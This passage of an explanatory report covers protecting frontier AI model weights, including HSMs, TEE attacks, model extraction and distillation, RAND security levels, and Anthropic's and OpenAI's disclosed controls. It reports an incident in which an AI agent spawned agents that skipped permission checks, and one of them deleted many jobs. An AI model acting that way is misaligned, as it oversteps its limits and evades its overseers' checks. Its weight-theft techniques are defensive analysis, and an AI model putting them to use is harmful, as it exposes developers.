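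The chipmakers don't plan to fix this. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) rules out mitigations because physical attacks are outside the product's scope, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position on scope. According to *TEE Anchor*, a proper fix requires changing the processor's encryption hardware. The Hacker News (2025) reported that software countermeasures would probably be expensive and that there was no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside research.

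The attacker has to install the interposer by hand, so *TEE Anchor* considers guarded data centres safer. This is true for outsiders, but less so for a technician whose job includes replacing memory modules. The attacker might not even need to enter the developer's building. They could buy a server, extract its attestation key and use it to impersonate a trustworthy machine. A key management system that accepts any genuine chip running the right code would accept the impostor, so it should also check that the machine belongs to the developer.

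HSMs are harder targets, though RAND judges that penetrating one is "difficult but possible" and within reach of skilled states, through methods such as drilling, chemicals, extreme cold and abnormal clock signals. That judgment rests mostly on expert opinion. RAND's public examples involve ordinary memory and chips rather than an HSM, so they show that the techniques exist but not how often they work against a device that erases its keys when it detects tampering.

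An attacker may also be able to learn a key without opening the hardware. RAND cites researchers who used $3,000 of equipment to extract decryption keys from a computer in another room by measuring its electrical emissions. Many experts think such leaks are too slow to expose a whole model, but a key is tiny. The weight module therefore has an advantage in principle, because a few bytes taken from it are almost useless to an attacker unless they are a key that decrypts a copy of the weights elsewhere.

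### Copying a model through its own interface

A customer can try to copy a model by working backwards from many of its responses to its weights, an attack called model extraction. RAND cites researchers who recovered one layer's weights, the embedding matrix, from several OpenAI models through ordinary customer access. Experts' views on extracting a whole model ranged from very easy to obviously infeasible.

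Arithmetic supports the sceptics' view, at least for an interface that returns only text. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits. At 100 tokens per second, a rate RAND considers for a single customer, extracting 500 GB would take about 75 years even if every bit revealed something new about the weights. A thousand accounts could cut that to about a month, which is why RAND wants developers to look for suspicious patterns across accounts. Interfaces that return probabilities for many tokens reveal more per request.

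Distillation avoids this limit because the attacker trains a new model to imitate the responses and doesn't need the original weights. The copy may be worse, but no HSM, TEE or weight module can prevent distillation, since the attacker uses only the responses the developer sells. A module could restrict the detail in each response. Beyond that, the developer has to rely on monitoring and closing accounts.

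### Can hardware stop the most capable states?

Some RAND interviewees doubted that any system could seriously hinder top-priority operations by the most capable states, which RAND defines as involving up to 1,000 people working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. In support of this view, many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of such attacks they knew of had never become public. One expert also said that secret government networks, though isolated, had about 300 unintended communications with the internet each year.

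The argument for hardware limits, like the argument for the weight module, is simplicity. A capable state may know of dozens of flaws in general-purpose software that nobody else has found, but a device that accepts only a few fixed commands gives it far fewer places to look for one.

The two views are more compatible than they sound. Hardware limits would remove the easiest routes, including the one that worked at DigiNotar, and leave a state with bribery, compromised suppliers and physical attack. A top-priority operation has the resources for all three. But RAND estimates that the leading states can each run more than 100 lesser operations a year, with budgets of up to $10 million, and hardware limits could plausibly stop many of these. Nobody can test the stronger claim about top-priority operations until a weight module exists, and perhaps not even then, since a successful theft might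 stay secret.

### What the protection costs

Strict key management can cause outages, and organizations may weaken security to avoid them. Microsoft used to manually replace the kind of key that Storm-0558 stole. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that Microsoft stopped replacing these keys altogether in 2021, after a major cloud outage linked to the process. Microsoft had planned to retire the stolen key, created in 2016, in March 2021, but it still worked two years later.

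An AI developer faces the same pressure. If the HSM is unavailable, servers that restart cannot load the model. If a false alarm makes the HSM erase its keys, the developer cannot decrypt the weights without a backup of the keys, which attackers could also steal. RAND warns that attackers may cause an outage in the hope that staff will connect an outside device to an isolated system to repair it. Its SL5 rules forbid connecting such devices even while the service is down.

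Research would slow down too. RAND notes that popular tools for debugging models and studying their inner workings give full access to the weights, which breaks its SL3 rules unless researchers use them on an isolated network. Outside that network, the output quota would limit how much data researchers could export. Exporting the activity of one layer with 16,000 values, at two bytes each, would produce 32 KB per token, so the monthly 1 GB would cover about 31,000 tokens, or some 23,000 words of text. The stricter limit of 33 MB a month would cover about 1,000 tokens. The experts disagreed most about the SL4 and SL5 measures that would significantly harm productivity, collaboration and culture.

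## How far have AI companies adopted them?

Anthropic and OpenAI have written about using hardware to protect weights, but neither says in those documents that it keeps the decryption keys in an HSM. This is only weak evidence that they don't. Anthropic (2026) redacts parts of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of its security and safety goals, partly to avoid revealing its current protections to attackers. A developer might also rely on HSMs without mentioning them, because a cloud key management system may keep its keys in HSMs.

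The table separates four things that are easy to confuse in company statements. It covers Anthropic's publications from 2024 to 2026 and OpenAI's proposals of May 2024. It leaves out Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, whose practices may be quite different.

| Technology | On sale? | Anthropic | OpenAI in May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys in an HSM | Yes | Use not disclosed | Mentioned as protection for other secrets |
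| Keys in a cloud key management system | Yes | Part of a 2025 design, use not disclosed | Not discussed |
| Confidential computing on accelerators | Yes | Design published in 2025, wider study considered in 2026 but not chosen | Called for as future work |
| Secure weight module | No | Not discussed | Not discussed |

### What Anthropic has disclosed

Most of the protections Anthropic has described limit who can reach the weights and how fast data can leave. In May 2025 it introduced protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) with the release of its model Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes some of the more than 100 new controls. One limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold weights, much as RAND recommends. Anthropic called its limits preliminary and expected to tighten them until a thief would struggle to copy a model before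 anyone noticed.

Another control is a two-person version of quorum approval. An employee who needs the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's consent, and the permission expires automatically. The security key proves who is logging in, which is a different job from an HSM's. Anthropic mentions encryption only in general terms and doesn't say where it keeps the keys that decrypt the weights. The October 2024 plans listed on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026) include fake weights as bait for intruders and research tools that give no direct access to the real weights, but no HSM.

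Anthropic's ASL-3 requires less protection against insiders than RAND's SL3, though the two are easy to confuse. ASL-3 covers insiders only if they have no access to the systems that process weights and can't request any. Anthropic classes employees who can request temporary access as "sophisticated" insiders and excludes them, along with state attackers who target the company specifically. Two-person approval still makes theft harder for these employees, but Anthropic doesn't promise that it is enough, and they are the people best placed to collude. Anthropic adopted this exclusion on May 14, 2025, the same month it activated ASL-3. Before then, it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state.

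The scope was much the same in August 2026, when Anthropic published a risk report. The report lists ten controls on weights, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on the security blog rud.is. Besides the data limits, two-person approval and physical login keys, the controls include restrictions on where staff may store data in the cloud and hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts. None is an HSM or confidential computing. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten without saying which six, so outsiders can't tell which controls have known gaps.

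Two incidents in the risk report give some idea of such gaps. In one, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources, and Anthropic was neither logging nor monitoring that employee's AI use. The agent started other agents that skipped permission checks, and Anthropic found out because one of them deleted a large number of jobs. In the other, in April 2026, contractors at data-labelling companies obtained an API key, a code that lets software use a model. They could use Claude Mythos Preview, then a restricted model, for about two weeks. They got no weights, and an HSM guarding the weights wouldn't have kept them out, because they didn't need access to the weights to use the model.

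### Anthropic's research and plans

Anthropic's 2025 paper with Pattern Labs explains how to run a finished model inside a TEE. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of its roadmap, lists more ambitious projects that the company was considering in February 2026. One was a study of whether it could adopt confidential computing throughout a model's research and development. Another was a pilot in which everyone, including researchers and the people who train models, would work through an interface and never handle raw weights. RAND's weight module is based on the same principle and enforces it with a tamper-resistant case.

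By April 2, Anthropic had chosen two other projects. It had planned to start only one to three projects from a longer list, so its choice doesn't show that it rejected either idea.

One of the chosen projects was a small prototype of Anthropic's main work under extreme security, including isolated networks. In May, after initial discussions, Anthropic was sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October 19 it had built prototype environments, mainly to measure how much isolation would reduce productivity, and said it planned to run models in isolated environments "in the near future". It had not focused on physical security to match.

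The other project checks that responses come from a particular set of weights. Anthropic now signs all its internal token traffic, which has revealed one harmless fault. Such checks could expose an attacker who altered or swapped a model, but not one who copied the weights and ran them elsewhere.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on July 8, also recommends "security roughly in line with RAND SL4" for the whole industry once models can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, or once they can automate or dramatically speed up AI research. SL4 is the level at which RAND wants keys to exist only inside TEEs. But Anthropic writes that it "cannot unilaterally and unconditionally commit to staying in line" with its industry recommendations.

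Anthropic gives competition as its reason, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. But it promises to delay its own work where necessary if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Nevo made a similar point about competition in 2025, but concluded that the government should pay for the missing technology.

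Anthropic thinks its models could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, but its deadline for completing most of a list of security improvements is July 1, 2027. In October 2026 it added the physical security of data centres to that list, because it is building more of its own. Owning the data centres would help with the physical attacks that TEEs handle badly, provided the company can trust the technicians who work in them.

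### What OpenAI proposed in 2024

OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (May 3, 2024) called for accelerators that could prove their identity and keep weights encrypted until they were loaded. A developer could encrypt the weights for one chip or a group of chips, so a copy taken from storage would be useless on any other chip. OpenAI presented this as a goal for research and investment. It called confidential computing on accelerators "nascent", expected it to have vulnerabilities, and said its success was far from certain.

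OpenAI also said that weights are harder to protect than other valuable secrets because they have to be online to be useful. A root certificate authority, by contrast, can lock its key in an HSM, split it among several people and keep it offline permanently. Some hardware can protect keys that are online, but OpenAI noted that it can perform only limited operations.

RAND used the same example, the root certificate authority, to argue for its weight module. The two positions are closer than they look, because OpenAI was describing existing devices, while RAND wanted a new one whose limited operations would include running a model. OpenAI's proposals are two and a half years old, so they are poor evidence of what it uses today.

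### How secure are the companies?

The forum post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that Anthropic falls short of the ASL-3 standard in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The standard aims to stop corporate espionage teams, but some of the machines that run Anthropic's models are in other companies' data centres. According to the post, a competent espionage team at Amazon, Microsoft or Google with unlimited physical access could extract the weights without too much difficulty.

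The 2025 attacks on TEEs make the technical part of this argument plausible, because the attackers needed only cheap equipment once they could open the server. It is less clear whether such a team could reach the right machine unnoticed, though the post suggests altering access logs or redirecting a new server's traffic. Anthropic says it requires partners that host its models to have equivalent controls, including access approval and protection against insiders. ASL-3 covers corporate spies but not sophisticated insiders, so the dispute also depends on which group a cloud provider's staff belong to.

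According to rud.is, Anthropic said in August 2026 that no frontier developer, including itself, could yet protect its weights from sophisticated insiders and from states using novel chains of unknown flaws. If that is right, every frontier developer is probably below SL4, the level that should stop most standard operations by leading state-backed groups. Anthropic knows its own systems better than its rivals', so its statement is stronger evidence about Anthropic than about other developers.

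### What developers can buy

Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell confidential computing through their clouds. That doesn't show that Google or Microsoft uses it for its own models. Amazon designed its Nitro servers so that its operators have no access to customers' data, put this guarantee in its service terms and had a third party verify it. This partly addresses the worry about cloud staff, but blocking an administrator's commands is easier than stopping a technician who opens the machine.

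Large models also need protection for the links between chips, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic left out of their design. Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, announced at the CES trade show in January 2026, is a rack of 72 accelerators and 36 main processors that encrypts every link among them. VentureBeat called it the first platform to provide confidential computing across a whole rack, but named no AI developer that uses it to protect weights. AMD has a competing rack, Helios, but VentureBeat describes AMD's priority as open standards, in contrast to Nvidia's confidential computing in every component.

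In a survey by the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, and the research firm IDC, 18% of organisations were using confidential computing in production and another 57% were running pilots. The survey combines these groups to report 75% adoption, which makes adoption look further along than it is. VentureBeat reports that 84% of respondents had difficulty validating attestations, a step required before a key is released. The survey covered organisations in general, so it provides little evidence about the few companies that hold frontier weights.

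OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, is trying to standardise that step. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the company's Weight Custody Manifest, released in September as a developer preview. The manifest addresses cases when a customer, such as a government, insists on running the model on its own machines. An HSM in the model developer's own building can't protect the weights there, and although a contract might forbid copying, the developer would have no technical way to enforce it.

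Under the standard, a key broker releases the decryption key only to a server whose attestation meets the developer's conditions, much as in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design. Each attestation must also answer a single-use challenge from the broker, so an attacker can't replay an old one. The developer can later withdraw access, which would stop the broker from releasing the key again but wouldn't recall weights that somebody had already extracted.

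The public demonstration runs the broker and the server's program in one ordinary process, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key, so it doesn't test the protocol on secure hardware. The 91 public tests check the protocol's logic against made-up certificates and skip the cryptographic verification of accelerators. OPAQUE says it also ran the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. That would be better evidence, but the claim comes from the company selling the technology.

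Even on real hardware, the broker couldn't distinguish a genuine chip from an attacker who had extracted the chip's signing key, as the TEE.fail team did in 2025. OPAQUE acknowledges this problem and points to research on it. The exchange doesn't require the broker to keep its own keys in an HSM, although a developer could choose to.

No comparable product exists for the weight module. RAND knew of none in 2024, and in July 2026 Gekker and colleagues still described a working module as a future project, probably several years from use. A module that competed with Nvidia's new rack would have to make similar hardware, along with its power supply and cooling, work through a tamper-resistant boundary. Each of the rack's 72 accelerators can read about 22 TB of memory per second, or roughly 1,600 TB per second for the whole rack.

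### Standards and reviews that could push adoption

The US government has started writing security guidance for AI data centres, but its first draft doesn't mention HSMs. NIST published the draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), in July and accepted public comments until September 25. It describes two related technologies, confidential computing and the hardware root of trust (a fixed component, such as a TPM, that checks software before it runs and protects keys). The draft encourages organisations to use recent advances in hardware security but doesn't require them to keep the keys to model weights in any particular place.

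Some of the draft's other suggestions resemble the controls that surround an HSM. Guo and Tomlinson want a person to give final approval for critical actions, such as putting a new model into service, and suggest that some high-security data centres limit how fast data can leave. They also count AI agents as potential insiders, which fits the incident on Anthropic's cluster. But they leave physical security, supply chains and staff to a separate project, and those are the areas where a tamper-resistant device would help most or where its supplier could compromise it.

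Private companies don't have to follow the NIST draft. In *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), the law firm Wiley Rein expects that the final version could still become part of government procurement rules and contracts, as earlier NIST publications have. Wiley Rein has a reason to stress the importance of NIST drafts because it advises clients on commenting on them, but contractors already have to follow NIST's general catalogue of security controls. A requirement for HSMs would have to come from a later version of the draft or from the contracts.

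Outside reviewers with enough access could find out where a company keeps its keys without the company telling attackers. Anthropic's scaling policy requires external review of a risk report if the report covers a model that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research and the public version leaves out important information. Reviewers would see everything except what Anthropic must withhold to obey the law or protect its legal rights. They would judge whether the report has enough information and sound reasoning, but the policy doesn't specifically require them to check how Anthropic stores its keys. In October 2026 Anthropic said it had also committed to embedding independent evaluators, with deeper access to internal information than outsiders usually get.
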